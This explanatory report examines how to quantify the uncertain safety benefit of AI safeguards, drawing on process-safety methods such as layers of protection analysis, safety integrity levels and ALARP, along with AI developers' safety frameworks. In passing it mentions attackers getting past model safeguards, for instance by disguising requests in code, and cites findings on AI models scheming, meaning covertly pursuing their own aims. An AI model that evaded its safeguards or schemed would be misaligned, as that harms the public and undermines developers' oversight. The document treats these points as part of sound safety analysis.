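# Quantifying the Uncertain Safety Benefits of AI Risk Mitigations

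## What a safety benefit is and why it is hard to measure

The safety benefit of an AI risk mitigation is the harm it prevents. A mitigation is any measure that should lower the probability or severity of harm from an AI system. Many mitigations are safeguards, which a developer builds into or around a system in use, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, and bans on abusive accounts. Others are further removed from the model, such as a channel for staff to report safety concerns.

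Safety cases and appraisals both rely on a judgment about this benefit. In a safety case, a developer argues step by step, from evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use. An appraisal is an assessment, before a decision, of whether a measure's benefits justify its costs. Both are difficult to produce because nobody can observe harm that did not happen.

### Risk with and without a mitigation

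*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) gives the standard definition from safety engineering, in which risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Analysts usually multiply the two. *CENTRY* (2026), which proposes a method for tracking AI risk over time, defines a system's risk as the expected magnitude of harm from its behaviour over a stated period. An analyst computes this by multiplying the probability of each possible outcome by the harm it would do, then adding up the products.

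Expected harm, or probability multiplied by severity, is a workable measure for losses that can be counted, but it fails for the most extreme harms. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a deployment carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity of that catastrophe would appear to be infinite. The expected harm would then be infinite too, and only a mitigation that eliminated the risk entirely could reduce it.

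This example uses invented figures to show how the quantities are related. Each year there are 20 serious attempts at some destructive act, and each successful attempt costs $1 billion. A company offers an AI assistant that could help the people making these attempts. The company can add safeguards for $90 million a year.

| Situation | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Expected successes a year | Expected harm a year |
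|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0.2% | 0.04 | $40 million |
| Assistant without safeguards | 2% | 0.4 | $400 million |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.5% | 0.1 | $100 million |

The $40 million is the baseline risk, the expected harm if the company did not deploy the assistant. The $400 million is the unmitigated risk, and the $100 million that remains with the safeguards in place is the residual risk. The safety benefit is unmitigated risk minus residual risk, or $300 million a year. Added risk is residual risk minus baseline risk, or $60 million a year, and is the extra expected harm from deploying the assistant with its safeguards.

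For simplicity, the example holds the number of attempts at 20. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI help with ransomware could raise both the success rate of attacks and their frequency, because each attack would take less time and skill.

Authors do not all use the same baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk when nobody uses large language models, which modellers estimate mainly from historical frequencies and past incidents. It calls the added risk from these models "marginal risk". *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same idea to cyberattacks, comparing a world with no significant use of AI with one in which every attacker uses it fully. According to the first paper, no such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose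 control of an AI system.

A developer can also use its competitors' risk as the baseline. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety framework lets the company justify deployment by the marginal increase in risk relative to competitors. On that baseline, added risk falls whenever a competitor releases something dangerous, even if no one's safeguards improve. Competitors also affect the safety benefit. If another company sold an equally capable assistant with no safeguards, attackers could switch to it, and the safeguards in the example would prevent much less than $300 million of harm.

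### What a safety case contains

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Safety cases have since spread to aerospace, railways, petrochemicals and defence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed using them for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems. In that paper's account, a safety case has an objective (what counts as safe enough), arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope outside which the case no longer holds. The system counts as unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

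In a short version of their own sketch, the claim is that the system does not pose unacceptable risk in its intended setting. The argument is that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it lacks a set of dangerous capabilities. The evidence is test results for those capabilities, the expert advice behind the choice of red lines, and reports from outside red-teamers, who deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

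That argument does not involve a safety benefit. Safety benefits matter when the model does have the dangerous capabilities, because the developer then has to argue that effective safeguards are in place, and the strength of that case depends on how much credit the safeguards deserve. Credit is the amount of risk reduction that an argument may count for a mitigation. In 2024 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote that capability tests were enough for risks such as irreversible loss of control, because existing models lacked the necessary capabilities. Developers now rely much more on safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how OpenAI puts layers of defence around its models and judges, at each stage of development, whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access.

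The limit in a safety case can be a probability. In Buhl and colleagues' sketch, risk becomes unacceptable at a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case for a coding agent at a company named RobotCorp. Its top claim is that the chance of unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. That is about 4 in 10,000 over a year, some 4,000 times looser than the limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, though the two limits cover different events. Both figures are illustrations, not agreed standards. The 2026 paper states that the RobotCorp case does not yet show the agent to be safe, only what a case could look like once the company has built the controls and gathered the evidence.

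The 1 in 10,000 probability in the RobotCorp claim is different from a reader's confidence that the claim is true. Someone could be 70% confident that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000, but the remaining 30% might include far greater risks.

Safety engineers have been sceptical of safety cases for AI. Feakins and colleagues object that advocates concentrate on the moment of deployment, whereas an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, which includes testing as one step. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that a method from mature technical systems suits a technology whose risks are numerous, ill-defined and hard to model, and they warn that it could create a false sense of safety. Companies are adopting safety cases nonetheless. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation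 before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, with full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced.

### Two decisions, two tests

A safety case has to show that residual risk is below a limit, while an appraisal has to show that the safety benefit exceeds the cost, so a mitigation can pass one test and fail the other.

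In the invented example, the appraisal is easy because the benefit is $300 million and the cost is $90 million. The safety case depends on a limit on residual risk, which the example has not yet specified. With a residual risk of $100 million, the assistant passes if the limit is $150 million a year but fails if it is $50 million, even though the benefit of its safeguards exceeds their cost.

An estimate may be accurate enough to justify buying a safeguard but far too rough to justify relying on it. If the safeguards are weaker than the company believes, and 1% of attempts succeed instead of 0.5%, residual risk rises to $200 million and the safety benefit falls to $200 million. The appraisal still favours the safeguards by a wide margin, but the safety case fails because residual risk exceeds the $150 million limit.

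British safety law combines the two tests under the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Ziosi and colleagues describe its three zones: risk that nothing can justify, risk that a duty-holder should reduce where reasonably practicable, and risk low enough to accept without further treatment. The cost test applies in the middle zone. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains this test in its guidance on cost-benefit analysis. Following a 1949 court ruling, a company must adopt a measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure that costs somewhat more than it saves may still be compulsory.

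How far costs may exceed benefits is a matter of judgement. HSE has no formula, but its nuclear inspectors start from rules of thumb under which costs may be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public and ten times for high ones. In the invented example, a further measure costing $80 million might halve the residual risk, saving another $50 million a year. The measure would fail a plain comparison of costs and benefits, but at a factor of two the company would have to adopt it, because $80 million is less than twice $50 million.

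The guidance also says that cost-benefit analysis cannot be the only argument in such a decision. It asks companies to vary their assumptions because they usually know little about how often accidents happen or how many people would die.

For frontier AI, there is often no defined limit on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that unless developers define their tolerances, it can be unclear how much residual risk they accept, and it can be hard even for their own staff to tell whether the mitigations are strong enough.

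### Why the benefit is hard to measure

The first obstacle is that measuring the safety benefit requires comparing what happens with the safeguards to what would have happened without them, and only the former can be observed. The company in the example can count only the attacks that succeed with its safeguards in place. It also cannot treat each blocked user as a prevented disaster, because 98% of attempts fail even with the unprotected assistant. Of the 20 attempts in a year, the safeguards change the outcome of 0.3 on average, or about one every three years, and the company could not identify which one even from a perfect log of refusals.

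Serious harm is rare, so the record of actual harm is nearly useless in the short run. In the example, if the attempts are independent of one another, the chance of a year with no successful attack is about 90% with the safeguards and 67% without them. Five such years in a row have a 61% chance with safeguards and a 13% chance without, so a single clean year is very weak evidence that the safeguards work. Real cases are harder than the example because the probabilities are not given. Ziosi and colleagues note that historical data are sparse or absent for exactly the low-probability, high-severity events that matter most. *Dark Speculation* (2025) adds that in drug regulation the list of things that could go wrong is often well known, whereas with frontier AI some of the relevant events may be ones that nobody has yet conceived of.

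Misuse is also hard to measure because a test gives a safeguard's success rate only against the attacks the testers tried, and attackers can try others. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on production models from seven companies. They report a similar weakness in machine unlearning, a family of techniques for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model. These techniques suppress the knowledge in most situations, but an adversary can often recover it with clever prompts or further training. A deployment decision has to cover the months after a test, and a risk reduction that was real on the day of the test may not last that long.

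Test conditions can mislead even when nobody adapts. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a November 2026 Anthropic paper argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations, where a user can shift the context over a long conversation. Refusal rates also don't directly measure how many attacks are prevented.

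The system itself also changes. *CENTRY* treats risk as a property of a model together with its data, computing resources and conditions of deployment, so a change in any of these can change the risk. Buhl and colleagues address this in their sketch by including an expiry condition. The case allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and supporting software, plus further training that uses up to 10% of the original computation. Beyond these limits, the developer must write a new case.

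Experiments cannot measure the benefits of some mitigations. A staff reporting channel may well prevent harm by bringing a known flaw to the attention of someone who can fix it, but no test gives the percentage by which it lowers an attack's success rate. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists tamper-proof storage of AI agents' activity records among OpenAI's proposals. Such storage should make incidents easier to investigate, but nobody knows how it would affect the next incident. These measures are still important, and Feakins and colleagues suggest that a safe organisation matters more as systems become more capable and remain opaque.

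AISI reported that researchers disagree strongly about how likely severe risks are and how well particular safety methods work, so expert opinion does not settle the matter either.

### Quantify, exclude or classify

People who write safety cases and appraisals deal with an uncertain benefit in three ways. They can quantify it by estimating the risk reduction as a number or a range. In its fullest version, this requires a model that estimates expected harm from test results. They can exclude it and give the mitigation no credit, as some engineering rules require for safeguards that fail certain conditions. Or they can classify it into one of a few ordered tiers, such as low, medium and high.

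Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI accepts risk estimates as a score such as "moderate" or "critical", as a matrix of probability and impact, or as ranges of percentages and euros. They warn that numbers can compress uncertainty and create a false sense of precision, and that some harms, such as discrimination, are hard to estimate clearly even in qualitative terms.

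How a safety benefit is treated can decide the outcome. If the company in the invented example quantifies the benefit at $300 million, it can carry out both tests, but the results are only as good as that estimate. If it excludes the benefit, its safety case has to rest on the unmitigated risk of $400 million, which is a cautious assumption. In an appraisal, excluding the benefit counts against the safeguards. They appear to cost $90 million and achieve nothing, so a decision-maker who trusted the figures would not buy them.

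A tier such as "high" avoids both results, but an appraiser cannot use it directly in either calculation because there is no way to subtract $90 million from it. The appraiser needs a monetised benefit, meaning one expressed in money, or at least a break-even value, which is the smallest risk reduction at which benefits equal costs.

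## How safety engineering counts, caps or excludes safeguards

Many chemical plants and fuel depots use layers of protection analysis (LOPA) to decide how much credit a safeguard deserves. Each safeguard that could stop an accident is a candidate "layer". Analysts give numerical credit to layers that meet strict conditions, cap that credit for ordinary equipment, and give all other safeguards none.

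*Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) traces LOPA to the 1990s, when the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American engineering body, developed it with companies including Dow. LOPA became the recommended method for British fuel depots after the Buncefield explosion of December 2005, when about 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed from a storage tank and the vapour ignited. The Process Safety Leadership Group, which included specialists from industry and the regulator, set out the rules in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009).

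### Multiplying failure probabilities

An analyst begins with one accident, such as a tank overflowing and exploding, and lists the events that could start it. For each event, the analyst estimates how often it would happen and multiplies that frequency by each protection layer's probability of failing when needed (its probability of failure on demand). The result is the expected frequency of the accident with the layers in place, which the analyst compares with a target.

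In one of Chambers's examples, operators direct fuel to the wrong tank once in every 200 transfers. A site with 50 transfers a year would make this mistake 0.25 times a year, so without protection a tank could overflow once every four years. Suppose the site has an alarm that fails to prompt the right response one time in 10, and a separate automatic shut-off that fails one time in 100. The overflow frequency falls to 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.00025 a year, which is once in 4,000 years. If the target were once in 100,000 years, the site would need to cut the risk by another factor of 25.

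The analyst also has to add up the frequencies of the causes. Chambers usually sees three to five credible causes in a study, including a stuck gauge, a miscalculation of the space left in the tank and a valve that will not close. Some analysts examine each cause separately and design only for the worst one, which can leave a site with too little protection. If four causes each occurred 0.25 times a year, there would be one dangerous event a year, and the site would need four times the risk reduction calculated for any one of them alone.

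### What earns credit

Under the Process Safety Leadership Group's rules, a protection layer must be effective, independent and auditable. An effective layer can detect the danger, determine what to do and act in time, without help from another layer. A high-level alarm on a tank does only part of this. To get credit for the alarm, the site must also count the operator who hears it and the valve or pump that stops the flow, and show that they have enough time to work.

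This condition excludes some useful measures. Fire protection systems get no credit for saving lives in a Buncefield-type explosion because they can't stop the vapour cloud from exploding or shield people from the blast, though they may get some for limiting pollution. Occasional, informal checks of the tanks also get no credit, but scheduled checks in a written procedure may.

To make a layer auditable, the site has to work out how the layer's performance could degrade, test for this regularly and keep the records. If the layer includes people, the group wants practical exercises as well as training certificates. It also warns against trusting a manufacturer's reliability figures, since equipment may perform considerably worse on a real site than in idealised tests.

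AI safeguards would meet these conditions to very different degrees. A classifier that blocks a dangerous answer before the user sees it can detect, decide and act. An account ban that comes a week after the answer is too late to stop that user's first attempt, but may prevent later ones. Tamper-proof activity logs would earn no credit by themselves, because they don't stop anything.

A layer that meets all three conditions can still have its credit capped. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety equipment, limits the credit for ordinary control systems, meaning the instruments and staff that run the plant day to day. The Process Safety Leadership Group gives the limit as a risk reduction factor of 10, so an analyst must assume the system fails at least one time in 10. HSE's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) puts the limit at "less than 10". The same cap applies to any automatic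 protection that does not conform to the standard.

When the control system could cause an accident, analysts must assume that it fails dangerously at least once per 100,000 hours, or about once every 11 years. They cannot use a lower rate even if the site's own records appear to support one. The group explains that small changes to an ordinary system's hardware and software may not go through the strict review that the standard requires. The site's records may therefore describe the system as it was before such a change.

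HSE guidance typically assumes that human operators in a well-designed system fail one time in 10. A rate of one in 100 may be achievable where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, and keeps these under review.

In the invented example, the safeguards reduce expected harm from $400 million to $100 million, a factor of four, so a cap of 10 would not affect them. But if the company could not check that its safeguards still worked, an analyst applying these rules would give them no credit and estimate expected harm at the full $400 million.

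### When layers fail together

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the layers fail independently. Suppose 1,000 dangerous requests reach an AI system with two layers of protection, each of which misses 10% of them. The first layer lets 100 through. If the layers fail independently, the second misses 10 of these, so 1% of the original requests get past both. But if the second layer misses half of what passes the first, 50 requests get through, or 5%. The two layers together then reduce risk by a factor of 20 instead of 100.

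Testing each layer separately would not reveal the problem. The second layer could miss 50 of the 100 requests that passed the first layer and 50 of the 900 that the first layer stopped, and its overall miss rate would still be 10%. Testers need to know its miss rate on requests that passed the first layer, which they can measure only by running it on those requests.

At a fuel depot, safeguards are usually dependent because they share a component. Chambers describes a tank whose gauge both controls filling and triggers the high-level alarm. If the gauge sticks, the operator sees a safe level and the alarm stays silent, so such tanks have a separate switch that cuts off the flow. Safeguards can also share staff. If an operator has failed to stop the transfer at the right level, an analyst may not be able to count on the same operator to respond to the alarm that follows.

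In the simplest form of LOPA, two layers that share any component count as one. The Process Safety Leadership Group also allows a more detailed form, in which the layers need only be "sufficiently" independent. The analyst must then study how each part, including the people, could fail. Some companies never credit the control system as a layer when it also caused the event, because independence is difficult to demonstrate.

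The strict rule would let AI developers count fewer safeguards. Feakins and colleagues sketch a way to reduce the risk that a model helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The developer first trains the model on human feedback, then adds deliberative alignment, which trains it to reason about written safety rules before answering. Both techniques act on the same model, so a strict analyst would treat them as one layer. A separate classifier is more plausibly independent, but a user who disguises a request in code might defeat both the classifier and the model's training.

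Attackers make the problem worse because they choose their inputs. A stuck gauge and a broken valve coincide only by chance unless they have a common cause. But someone trying to misuse an AI system can keep searching for a request that gets past every layer, so two safeguards that look independent on a random sample of requests may fail together on the requests attackers choose.

### Safety integrity levels

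If the existing layers are not enough, a site can install an automatic safety system, and the size of the remaining gap determines how reliable that system must be. Engineers express this requirement as a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four tiers in the international standard IEC 61508. The 61508 Association's slides *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) give the bands for systems that act only when needed:

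| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Required risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The site in the first example needed a further factor of 25, so it would need a SIL 1 system. The cap on ordinary equipment is at the bottom of this scale, so no ordinary control system can qualify for even the lowest level.

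Engineers can calculate the probability for hardware that fails at random. Suppose a shut-off valve fails unnoticed once every 50 years on average, and staff test it once a year. Each fault will last about six months on average before a test reveals it, so the valve is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1% of the time. That puts it in the SIL 1 band. If staff test it every six months, the figure falls to 0.5%, which is in the SIL 2 band. Auditability matters so much in LOPA partly because an untested valve is more likely to be broken with each year that passes.

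Unlike wear, a programming error is present in software from the start, and it causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise. The IEC, which publishes the standard, groups software errors with wrong specifications and human error as "systematic" failures, and says integrity levels exist because these failures are important (IEC, 2022). Engineers cannot calculate the probability of a systematic failure from rates of wear, so they follow stricter development methods for higher integrity levels.

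The best-known objection to integrity levels is that their bands are numerical, but there is little evidence that following the methods for SIL 3 produces software that fails between one time in 1,000 and one in 10,000. The level may look like a failure rate but actually reflect how carefully a team worked. Critics also complain that buyers treat a SIL as a mark of quality for a component, when it applies to a particular safety function in a particular installation.

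The objection about software applies even more strongly to AI safeguards, whose failures are almost all systematic. A prompt that defeats a model's training today will probably defeat the same model tomorrow, and routine maintenance will not prevent it.

A SIL also measures the ratio by which risk falls, which differs from the safety benefit. The safeguards in the invented example reduce risk by a factor of four, too little for SIL 1, yet they prevent $300 million of harm a year. A SIL 3 system on a hazard with an expected harm of $1 million a year prevents less than that.

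### Reducing risk as far as is reasonable

A site that meets its target may still have to do more under Britain's "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) rule, which requires further measures unless the money, time or trouble they take is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The 1949 judgment behind the rule, which HSE quotes, lets an owner refuse a measure when the risk is "insignificant in relation to the sacrifice."

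HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* gives the example of a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340 others, 40 of them permanently. The probability of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will operate for 25 years. Using official values from 2003, including about £1.34 million for each death, HSE puts the benefit of eliminating the risk at £9,283. Because the consequences are so severe, costs might have to be about ten times the benefits to count as grossly disproportionate. The company might therefore have to spend up to about £93,000, and it would have to justify using a factor smaller than ten.

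An economist would normally stop at £9,283, where the cost equals the benefit. *ALARP—What does it really mean?* tries to resolve this apparent conflict between gross disproportion and ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The usual argument for stopping at £9,283 is that any further money could prevent more harm elsewhere. But the gross-disproportion test does not require the company to spend the money elsewhere, so a company that escapes the duty may keep it.

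HSE does not let a company use these calculations to avoid a legal duty, justify an intolerable risk or excuse evidently poor engineering. A company can use them to reject established good practice only if it demonstrates unequivocally that its alternative is at least as effective. It must count every reduction in risk that a measure brings, including reductions in risks the measure was not designed to address, but it can count only necessary costs that the company itself bears.

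Uncertainty also weakens the case for refusing a safeguard. HSE notes that the inputs to a calculation may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. Unless the company has already used the most cautious values, exceeding the disproportion factor by less than that margin is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. In the invented example, suppose a further safeguard costs $180 million a year and would prevent $50 million of harm. The cost is 3.6 times the benefit, or 1.8 times what a disproportion factor of two allows. If the estimate of the benefit could be wrong by a factor of three, the company would have a convincing case for refusing only if the safeguard cost more than $300 million.

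Doubt about a safeguard's benefit can therefore have opposite effects in the two kinds of decision. It reduces the credit the safeguard gets, sometimes to zero, when a company claims that its plant is safe, but it is a reason to buy the safeguard when the company wants to avoid doing so. Both rules favour caution and place the burden of proof on the company.

It is less clear how ALARP would work for frontier AI. HSE starts from good practice and turns to cost-benefit analysis mainly where good practice is missing, outdated or unsuitable. Frontier AI has few settled standards, so companies would have to rely on cost-benefit analysis with very little data. Feakins and colleagues also suggest using ALARP to handle the apparently infinite severity of existential catastrophe, because a company could deploy once the cost of reducing risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.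 But this works only if someone assigns the catastrophe a finite severity, since no cost can be disproportionate to an infinite benefit.

### Tiers in AI safety frameworks

AI developers use tiers too. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework has three tiers each for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control. A model reaches the second CBRN tier if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It reaches the third if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole production process for a biological threat without human intervention.

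For the second tier, OpenAI compares the model's help with an explicit baseline, which is what a novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Unlike a baseline set by competitors, this one does not change when another company releases something dangerous. OpenAI has no comparable tiers for harmful manipulation. It regards its work on manipulation as exploratory and expects monitoring after deployment to be more useful than tests beforehand.

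When a model reaches a higher tier, OpenAI considers whether the safeguards are sufficient and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high, it does not deploy the model unless further measures "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI's framework defines severe harm to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but its tiers do not give the probability of such an incident or the factor by which safeguards must reduce that probability.

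Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels and Anthropic's AI Safety Levels have a similar gap, because neither company stated how much its safeguards had to reduce the probability of harm. DeepMind's levels mark the capabilities at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. Reaching one leads to a safety case before release and stronger security for the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. In the 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make CBRN weapons required the ASL-3 safeguards, which had to withstand persistent attempts at misuse and protect the weights from theft.

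The EU code, which the European Commission published in 2025, requires developers to define their own tiers. These must be measurable, defined mainly in terms of capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Developers must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for later improvements in the model, for tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and for users possibly getting around the safeguards. The code does not specify how large the margin should be.

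OpenAI applies a margin when it assigns models to tiers. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. It also treats the abilities it finds in a one-time test as a minimum, because better prompting or supporting software may reveal more. This margin affects how dangerous OpenAI assumes a model to be, but not how much credit its safeguards should get, which is what LOPA caps.

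An AI company's capability tier is therefore a rough class of unmitigated risk, while a safety integrity level (SIL) is a class of required risk reduction. An engineer who has to provide SIL 2 knows that the system may fail at most one time in 100, but a safety team whose model has reached the second tier knows only that it needs strong safeguards, and still has to decide whether blocking 90% of attacks is enough.

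Feakins and colleagues consider whether integrity levels could fill this gap. They see the AI companies' levels as a potential counterpart to SILs, though SILs tend to rest on industry standards, while companies set their own AI levels under voluntary commitments. They would like standards for the particular hazards within each level, and point to the car industry's own integrity levels in ISO 26262. They acknowledge "long-standing reservations about SILs" but think equivalent standards for AI could clarify what developers do and how they measure it.

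They are less hopeful about quantification, because they think many quantitative methods from safety engineering may not work well for systems as unpredictable and uncertain as frontier AI. They identify one argument that resembles a claim of risk reduction. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that deliberative alignment could reduce scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. A tenfold reduction would put the technique at the threshold of SIL 1. But the percentages come from tests, and a SIL applies to performance in service, so the comparison holds only if the model behaves the same way in both.

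*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that traditional safety cases assume engineers can specify a system, analyse its known failures and then keep the approved version fixed. Many AI applications rely on another company's model, and their owners have no control over its updates. IEC 61511 caps the risk reduction credited to ordinary control systems because small changes may escape review. By the same reasoning, a safeguard that relies on a model another company can change should face at least as strict a cap.

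Another proposal from safety engineers, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), places less weight on levels. Habli, who also worked on the paper with Feakins, developed it with colleagues at the University of York. It calls for a safety case that is balanced, integrated and grounded. "Balanced" means that the case considers safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and equity, and is open about the trade-offs. A developer would have to argue that the remaining risk is tolerable given the system's benefits and how fairly those benefits and the risks are distributed.

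This would bring into the safety case some questions that usually belong in an appraisal. It could also lead readers to confuse the benefit of an AI system with the safety benefit of its safeguards. A very useful assistant may justify accepting more residual risk, but its usefulness is not evidence that the safeguards work.

### What tiers hide

A tier shows the range a risk falls in, but not where in that range it lies. Suppose an accident would cost $1 billion, and a company sorts such accidents into tiers by yearly probability, one of which runs from 0.1% to 1%. A safeguard that cuts the probability from 0.9% to 0.11% prevents $7.9 million of expected harm a year, but the accident stays in the same tier, so the safeguard appears to have achieved nothing. Another that cuts it from 0.11% to 0.09% prevents only $200,000 of expected harm a year, but moves the accident down a tier. A company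 that rewarded its staff for moving risks into lower tiers would therefore encourage them to work on risks just above a boundary.

Tiers can even put risks in the wrong order. Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) shows that a risk matrix, which combines a band for likelihood with a band for severity, can give the smaller of two risks a higher rating. Cox argues that when more frequent accidents tend to be less severe, using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random.

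The matrix in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* can put an accident with fewer expected deaths in a stricter class. An accident that would kill 10 people and has a probability of 9 in 10 million a year counts as "broadly acceptable". One that would kill 11 people and has a probability of 1.1 in 10 million a year falls in the stricter class, where the company must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Yet the first has more than seven times the expected deaths, about 9 per million years compared with 1.2. One extra death can hardly explain such different treatment, even though people may reasonably want extra protection against very large accidents.

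The main defence of tiers is that they avoid the false precision that Ziosi and colleagues warn about. If an estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, an apparent fall from 0.9% to 0.11% may not be real, and reporting only a tier avoids implying that it is. The Process Safety Leadership Group met this problem in practice and chose not to publish standard probabilities for factors such as the weather or the chance of ignition, because analysts tended to copy figures from the literature without their caveats.

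That is a good reason not to quote 0.11% as if it were a measurement, but it supports tiers less well, because someone still has to decide which side of a boundary the risk is on. An analyst who cannot tell 0.9% from 0.11% cannot tell 0.11% from 0.09% either, yet 0.11% and 0.09% fall into different tiers. A safety margin helps by moving borderline cases into the more dangerous tier, but it does not show how much a safeguard has reduced the risk.

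A company could instead publish its estimate as a range next to the tier. The tier would still determine what the company has to do, but an appraiser could calculate the safety benefit at both ends of the range and see whether the decision changes.

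## Formal analysis of confidence in a claimed risk reduction

A range such as 0.11% to 0.9% gives an analyst's estimate of a failure probability, but not how confident the analyst is that the true value lies in that range. As with RobotCorp's 1 in 10,000, the probability in a claim is separate from confidence in the claim. Confidence that "the safeguard misses at most 1% of dangerous requests" depends on evidence such as how many requests the company tested and how closely those requests resembled what attackers would send.

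*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) compares confidence in a safety claim to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster predicts a sunny day and such forecasts are wrong one time in 20, the forecaster can be 95% confident in the prediction. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, not how sunny the day will be. A developer can often trade the strength of a claim for confidence in it. "The system poses no cyber risk" is a strong claim that few people would believe, while "the chance of serious harm is at most 1%" is weaker but easier to support.

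### How doubt limits credit

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, combined the two quantities into a single probability of failure. They considered an expert who is willing to say only that a system's failure probability is at most y, with doubt x that this is true. The worst case consistent with that statement has two parts:

- With probability 1 − x the claim is true, and the system fails as often as the claim allows. This contributes (1 − x)y.
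- With probability x the claim is false, and the system always fails. This contributes x.

The expected probability of failure is therefore at most (1 − x)y + x, or x + y − xy.

If a company is 95% confident that its safeguard misses at most 1% of dangerous requests, x is 0.05 and y is 0.01. The bound is 0.05 + 0.01 − 0.0005, or 5.95%, and almost all of it comes from the doubt. The same formula gives these bounds for other claims:

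| Confidence in the claim | Claim: misses at most 10% | Claim: misses at most 1% | Claim: misses at most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 19% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 95% | 14.5% | 5.95% | 5.1% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 1.99% | 1.1% |
| 99.9% | 10.1% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

At 95% confidence, a company gains very little by claiming a miss rate of 0.1% instead of 1%. It would do better to look for more evidence for the 1% claim.

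The bound also limits how much risk reduction can be credited to a mitigation. A 1% miss rate would reduce risk by a factor of 100, but 5% doubt about that claim raises the bound to 5.95%, which reduces risk by a factor of only about 17. With 5% doubt, the credited factor cannot exceed 20, however low the claimed miss rate. The process industry caps the credited factor for ordinary control systems at 10, which has the same effect as a permanent doubt of 10%.

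Showing that a failure probability is very low requires extreme confidence. To show that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, an expert could make the stronger claim of less than once in 10,000, but would need 99.91% confidence in it. For a target of once in 100,000, the expert would need more than 99.999% confidence, however strong the claim. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express such confidence, or be believed if they did. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch, a one in ten million chance per year, would require more than 99.99999% confidence. A reader who is 70% confident in the RobotCorp claim of less than 1 in 10,000 gets an upper bound of about 30% on the failure probability.

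These figures are so high because the formula uses a 100% miss rate whenever a claim is false. A safeguard that misses more than 1% of requests will rarely miss all of them. If the company could show that the miss rate would be at most 10% even if its main claim were wrong, the bound would fall from 5.95% to 1.45%. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that a model can include this second limit but consider such models harder to defend, since the company has to justify that limit as well.

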